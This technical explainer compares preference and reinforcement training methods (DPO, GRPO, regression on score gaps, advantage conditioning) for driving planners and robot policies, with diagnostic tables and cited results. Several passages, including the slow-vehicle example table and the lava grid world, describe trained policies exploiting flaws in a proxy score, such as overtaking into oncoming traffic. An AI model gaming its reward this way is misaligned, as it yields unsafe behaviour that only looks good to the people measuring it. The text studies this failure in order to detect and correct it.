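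The engineer should also count ties and record which part of the score determined each label. Zhu and colleagues found ties for the top PDMS in 61% of their difficult scenes, and a share that high means the score's thresholds are too coarse. If progress determines nearly all the other labels, the car mainly learns from the pairs to drive further.

### During training: look beyond the margin

The margin between the two implicit rewards also rises in runs that collapse. In the gripper example, the margin reached 2.2 only after the mean had gone far past the winner, when the KL divergence from the reference policy was 60.5. To estimate this divergence, an engineer draws fresh candidates from the current policy and averages their log-ratios:

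$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)},\qquad y_i\sim\pi_\theta$$

The stored pairs cannot provide this estimate, because they do not contain the behaviour to which probability has moved.

| What the logs show | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Margin rises, winner's log-ratio falls far below zero | The loss does not fix absolute probabilities | The loss |
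| Margin rises, KL divergence hardly changes | The losers were already improbable | Choice of candidates |
| Margin rises on training pairs but not on new ones | Too few pairs | Amount of data |
| Margin stays near zero | Contradictory labels, or a policy that cannot represent the preference | Labels, then the type of policy |
| KL divergence rises while an independent measure falls | Overoptimisation | Number of steps and beta, then the score |

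The margin also measures only change from the reference policy, so the loss can fall while the loser stays more likely than the winner, as it can with IPO. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen when the optimal RLHF policy does not prefer the winners, and that DPO and RLHF are then no longer equivalent. A simple check is to record how often the trained policy gives the winner a higher probability than the loser. If it rarely does, beta may be too large or the reference policy too weak.

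A lower DPO loss also does not guarantee a higher win rate, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy*. They recommend choosing between saved versions of the policy by win rate, which is how often fresh samples from the policy beat samples from a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy. Measuring a win rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 comparisons by an independent judge.

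### After training: test what the score did not measure

EPDMS, the extended version of PDMS, is an obvious second measure for driving planners. Zhu and colleagues used it to rescore the plans of the seven planners they had compared before and after optimisation. They also measured plan-following error, the largest distance between the planned path and the path the simulated car follows. An asterisk again marks a change that failed at least one statistical check.

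| Planner | Change in PDMS | Change in EPDMS | Change in plan-following error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.042 | +0.019 | +0.32 m |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.035 | +0.017 | +0.40 m |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.026 | +0.019 | −0.05 m |
| DiffusionDrive, v1 to v2 | +0.029 | +0.003* | +0.66 m |
| NoRD | +0.108 | +0.097 | +0.00 m* |
| GTRS-Dense | +0.010 | +0.003* | −0.05 m |
| TOAD | +0.001* | −0.003 | +0.01 m |

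EPDMS improved less than PDMS in all seven comparisons. DiffusionDrive gained almost nothing on EPDMS, and its plan-following error more than doubled. When a gain largely disappears under a second measure, the engineer should reconsider the choice of score. But a gain on both PDMS and EPDMS is weak evidence of better driving, because the two share most of their components.

The next test is whether the policy can handle the results of its own actions. According to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the second stage of the newer NAVSIM benchmark starts the car from a shifted position or heading, so the planner has to correct an error. A planner that does well from recorded positions but badly from shifted ones probably trained on too few states that need a recovery. Full closed-loop tests go further. On Bench2Drive, which Shang and colleagues used, a route counts as a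 success only if the car arrives in time without a traffic violation. If single plans improve but closed-loop driving gets worse, the likely causes are the simulated controller and the short length of the scored plans.

Ordinary tests seldom reveal rare failures. If a policy does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, a test of 100 runs has only about a 10% chance of including it. An engineer can search for such behaviour by drawing many candidates per scene, keeping those with the highest proxy scores and having people review the ones that do worst on an independent measure. The engineer can also make a good trajectory worse in one respect and check whether the score falls, as Zhu and colleagues did by shifting trajectories sideways. Any bad candidate with a high score has a fault that the score fails to penalise. If the trained policy produces such candidates more often than the reference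 policy did, training has already exploited that failure.

### Why turn a score into pairs?

Pairs make sense for human judgement, because people find it easier to compare two candidates than to give each one a consistent number. An automatic score already provides that number, and converting it to a preference label discards information.

One reason to still use pairs is that they save time, since an engineer can generate and score the candidates once and then train without running the policy again. GRPO generates new outputs during training. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on their research agent, each step took 20 to 30 minutes, so 50 steps took about a day.

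Pairs also do not depend on the score's scale. PDMS, its square and its logarithm all rank candidates in the same order, so they produce the same labels. This helps when the order of the scores is more reliable than the gaps between them, as when a language model rates answers from 1 to 10. Finally, the policy learns what to avoid from the losers, which helped in Tian and Goel's traffic simulations and FlowPRO's robot trials.

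Against this, the labels hide the size of each gap, and stored pairs give no feedback on what the new policy does.

### Supervised training on the best candidates

The simplest alternative is to keep the candidates that score above a threshold $c$ and imitate them:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{S(x,y)>c\}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the score, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for candidates above the threshold and 0 for the rest. If the candidates come from the reference policy, the best solution is the reference policy with the rejected candidates removed. The remaining candidates keep their relative odds, and training does not push the policy beyond them. When Huh and Mohapatra repeated this process, they also discarded samples with low probability under their original model, which limited the drift between rounds.

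The method improves slowly if the threshold is low. Suppose a robot chooses a good grasp half the time, and an engineer samples two grasps and trains the policy to imitate the better one. At least one of the two is good in 75% of cases, so the trained policy chooses a good grasp 75% of the time, even with unlimited data. Zhang and Ranganath prove more generally that supervised training on preferred samples need not reach the highest possible win rate.

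Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, compared this approach with two that use a critic, a learned estimate of the future reward after each action. One leaves the policy unchanged, samples actions from it and executes the one with the highest estimate. The other trains the policy to produce actions with high estimates. The robots practised many simulated tasks at once. When the training tasks were varied enough, all three approaches somewhat improved performance on new tasks, but the critic-based ones improved it substantially more. Training the policy with the critic worked best.

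### Regression on score gaps

Another option keeps the pairs but replaces the label with the difference in score. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train the difference in implicit reward to match it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(S(x,y_1)-S(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}+\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

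With beta at 0.1, a score gap of 0.01 changes the odds between two candidates by a factor of 1.1 and a gap of 0.5 by a factor of 148, but DPO would treat both pairs alike. Fisch and colleagues also prove that, if each candidate appears in only one pair and has its own parameter, some policies that minimise the DPO loss put nearly all their probability on candidates that are not in the data.

The regression has a finite target, and with sufficiently diverse pairs it has the same solution as maximising the score with a KL penalty. The engineer can still compute every score in advance, so training is almost as simple as with DPO. But the loss again depends only on a difference between the two candidates, so with few pairs both can lose probability. The scale of the score also matters. If someone reports PDMS out of 100 and leaves beta unchanged, the gap of 0.01 becomes 1, and the factor rises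 from 1.1 to about 22,000.

Fisch and colleagues also propose a cautious version for uncertain scores. It uses a family of reward models and maximises the policy's improvement under whichever model gives the smallest improvement. In their language-model experiments, regression did about as well as DPO with unbiased preference data and significantly better with biased data, especially in the cautious version. The cautious version protects against a flaw only if at least one model in the family does not share it. For example, if five driving scores all leave out traffic direction, overtaking into oncoming traffic would raise all five.

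### Training directly on the score

Policy-gradient methods generate new attempts with the current policy, score them, and make the better ones more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also trains a value function to estimate how much better each action was than expected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without a value function. It makes several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the group's average. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WMPO*, use this form for robots:

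$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},\qquad \text{maximise}\;\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon_1,1+\epsilon_2)\,\hat A_i\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho$ is an action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the robot made the attempt. The clipping removes the incentive to change this ratio too far in one update. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage $\hat A$ of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the group provides no signal.

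GRPO also loses some information about the size of score gaps, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four attempts, the last attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1 or 0.900, 0.900, 0.900 and 0.904. An engineer who leaves DPO because it treats tiny and large gaps alike may therefore have the same problem with GRPO.

Several driving planners now use such methods. *WAM-Flow* (2025) raised its PDMS from 86.7 to 90.3 using GRPO with a simulator. *GRAVA* (2026) raised its score from 82.10 to 90.48 using reinforcement learning on complete sequences of reasoning and actions, but performance declined when training went on too long without a new selection of scenes. Shang and colleagues reached a similar 90.0 with DPO, but the planners have different designs and starting points, so these scores don't show which training method is better.

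Engineers can also set explicit limits on unwanted behaviour. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* tested this in a grid world with a limit on how often the agent could enter lava. The stronger of two versions entered lava as often as the limit allowed, because crossing it helped complete the task. Engineers should therefore set a limit at a level they would accept the agent reaching.

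### Advantage conditioning

Advantage conditioning uses good and bad actions without pushing any of them away. *ExToken* (2026) summarises the steps of one such method, RECAP. A value function first estimates the advantage $A(s,a)$ of each recorded action, meaning how much better it was than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. A marker $I$ is 1 if the advantage exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The policy then learns to imitate every action, both with and without the marker as an input:

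$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid I,s)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. When the robot is working, the engineer sets $I$ to 1 to request the better kind of action.

Both terms are ordinary imitation losses, so making every recorded action improbable cannot reduce them, although it can reduce the DPO loss. They also work with flow matching, where exact likelihoods take a lot of computation. However, the method again discards information about magnitude, since an action just above the threshold gets the same marker as an excellent one.

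*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) used RECAP to train robots on their own attempts and on expert corrections. RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour on a varied laundry task and on making espresso. The paper compares RECAP with two other training methods on the same robot data, including one that weights imitation by advantage, but neither is DPO.

### Comparisons of DPO with policy gradients

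Zhu, Yan and colleagues gave DPO and GRPO the same number of attempts to learn from. They started with a vision-language-action model fine-tuned on 300 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks or fitting parts together. DPO trained on pairs of successful and failed attempts. Their own method, WMPO, used the attempts to adjust a world model, a video model that predicts what the camera will see after each action. WMPO then ran GRPO on attempts generated by that model. The last column gives the average result on three tasks with a changed position, background or texture.

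| Training | 128 attempts | 1,280 attempts | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 33.6% | 23.7% |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 37.1% | 24.7% |
| DPO | 37.3% | 42.4% | 19.5% |
| GRPO in the world model | 47.1% | 57.6% | 29.6% |

DPO did better than GRPO with both budgets because it could reuse every attempt, while GRPO in the standard set-up needed at least 512 attempts for one update. GRPO could therefore make only one or two updates with 1,280 attempts. A smaller batch allowed more updates but made them less stable. With 512 test runs per method, DPO's lead of 5.3 points at the larger budget has a standard error of about 3.

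Once the world model supplied enough attempts, GRPO was clearly better than DPO. In changed scenes, DPO did worse than the original policy, mostly because success with the new background fell from 46.1% to 34.4%. Zhu, Yan and colleagues suspect that DPO had learned to rely on irrelevant visual details. Collecting 128 new attempts per round did not help DPO because its training was unstable. On a real robot, the original policy succeeded in 16 of 30 attempts, DPO in 18 and WMPO in 21. Thirty attempts are too few to separate the methods.

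Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared PPO, GRPO and DPO, with two random seeds each, on a simulated task in which a robot arm puts objects on a plate. PPO did best, eventually succeeding in 94% of attempts on the training tasks and 71% with unfamiliar objects. Imitating 16,000 demonstrations gave 78% and 45%.

The comparison put DPO at a disadvantage. DPO was trained with GRAPE's loss on stored attempts, and the score gave only 0.1 for holding the right object and 1 for placing it, so many failed attempts had the same score. PPO, meanwhile, learned from new attempts throughout training. The result may reflect the value of new attempts more than the difference between the losses.

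DPO did slightly better in other studies. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a planner that writes plans for another policy to carry out. The success rate was 0.21 with DPO and 0.18 with GRPO, and 166 instructions went unsolved with DPO, compared with 175 with GRPO. The paper attributes this to the planner only needing to rank alternative plans for the same instruction, but a difference of nine instructions could be chance. *CrossVLA* (2026) also found that DPO did better than GRPO with the computing budget available, on the one set of robot tasks tested.

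The training software can affect results as much as the choice of algorithm. *D-VLA* (2026) ran PPO and GRPO in three training systems, on one robot task and from the same starting policy. PPO beat GRPO by 8 to 16 points in all three, but GRPO's own success rate varied by more than that between systems, from 58.8% to 78.7%. A comparison that uses one implementation of each method could easily come out differently with other implementations.

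For research agents, the evidence is indirect. DPO raised the score of Zhou and colleagues' agent by 2.4 points on the Chinese BrowseComp test. They also list other projects' results on this test, where reinforcement learning raised a 30-billion-parameter agent from 28.3 to 44.1 and lowered a nine-billion-parameter agent from 15.7 to 15.1. These agents had different models and training data, so the training method may not explain the differences.

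These results suggest that DPO has an advantage when attempts are scarce, and policy gradients when a simulator can supply many. No study here compares the two methods with both the same supply of new attempts and equally detailed scores.

### The same flaw under every method

None of these methods corrects a systematic error in the score, as the example of the car behind a slow vehicle shows. The proxy scores are again 1 for overtaking through the oncoming lane, 0.9 for following sensibly and 0.8 for hanging back, although overtaking has a true quality of 0. The table shows the best solution for each method's objective.

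| Method | Hangs back | Follows sensibly | Overtakes | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| Imitating candidates that score at least 0.9 | 0% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.90 |
| Imitating the best of 64 candidates | 0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 0.84 |
| Advantage conditioning, threshold at the mean score | 0% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.90 |
| Regression on score gaps, beta 0.1 | 46.0% | 53.5% | 0.5% | 0.76 |
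| Policy gradient with a KL penalty, beta 0.1 | 46.0% | 53.5% | 0.5% | 0.76 |
| Policy gradient without a penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| DPO on all pairs, labels always favouring the higher score | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Overtaking becomes more common in every row. Imitation with a threshold looks safest here only because the car rarely overtook to begin with. If it had started by hanging back 70% of the time and choosing each of the other two actions 15% of the time, the same threshold would make it overtake in half of all cases, and its true quality would fall from 0.56 to 0.45. Real training may never reach the limits in the last two rows, but stopping early still leaves the policy partway towards them. Zhu, Yan and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO to save memory and encourage new behaviour, so their objective doesn't penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

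In experiments that support this, Zhu, Qu and colleagues found the same kinds of gap in driving scores after reinforcement learning, distillation and search. A learned simulator can also add errors. In one of WMPO's imagined attempts, the video model did not show a part getting stuck, although the real robot failed at that point. WMPO's reward model was accurate on recorded attempts, but it counted an attempt as successful if any short clip looked like a success, so one misleading clip could make it count a failure as a success. If the label audit finds a systematic error, the engineer should therefore correct the score before trying another loss.

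### When each method fits

Supervised selection is the sensible first experiment when the starting policy already produces good candidates fairly often. It takes little compute, rarely collapses, and provides a baseline for checking whether a pair-based method gains anything from the rejected candidates.

Pairs are a good fit when a score ranks candidates more reliably than it measures the gaps between them, especially if new attempts are hard to collect and the rejected candidates are realistic near misses. Human corrections meet these conditions better than most automatic scores. If the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful, regression on them uses the same stored candidates and loses less information, but it needs several varied candidates per situation and a beta that matches the score's scale.

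Policy gradients suit tasks with a fast, accurate simulator and a score that has held up under a deliberate search for flaws. Without that search, their ability to find new behaviour is a risk because it can lead to high-scoring mistakes that no stored candidate contains. Advantage conditioning is better suited to a large collection of real robot attempts of mixed quality, particularly when the policy uses flow matching. It needs a value function accurate enough to put most actions on the right side of the threshold.
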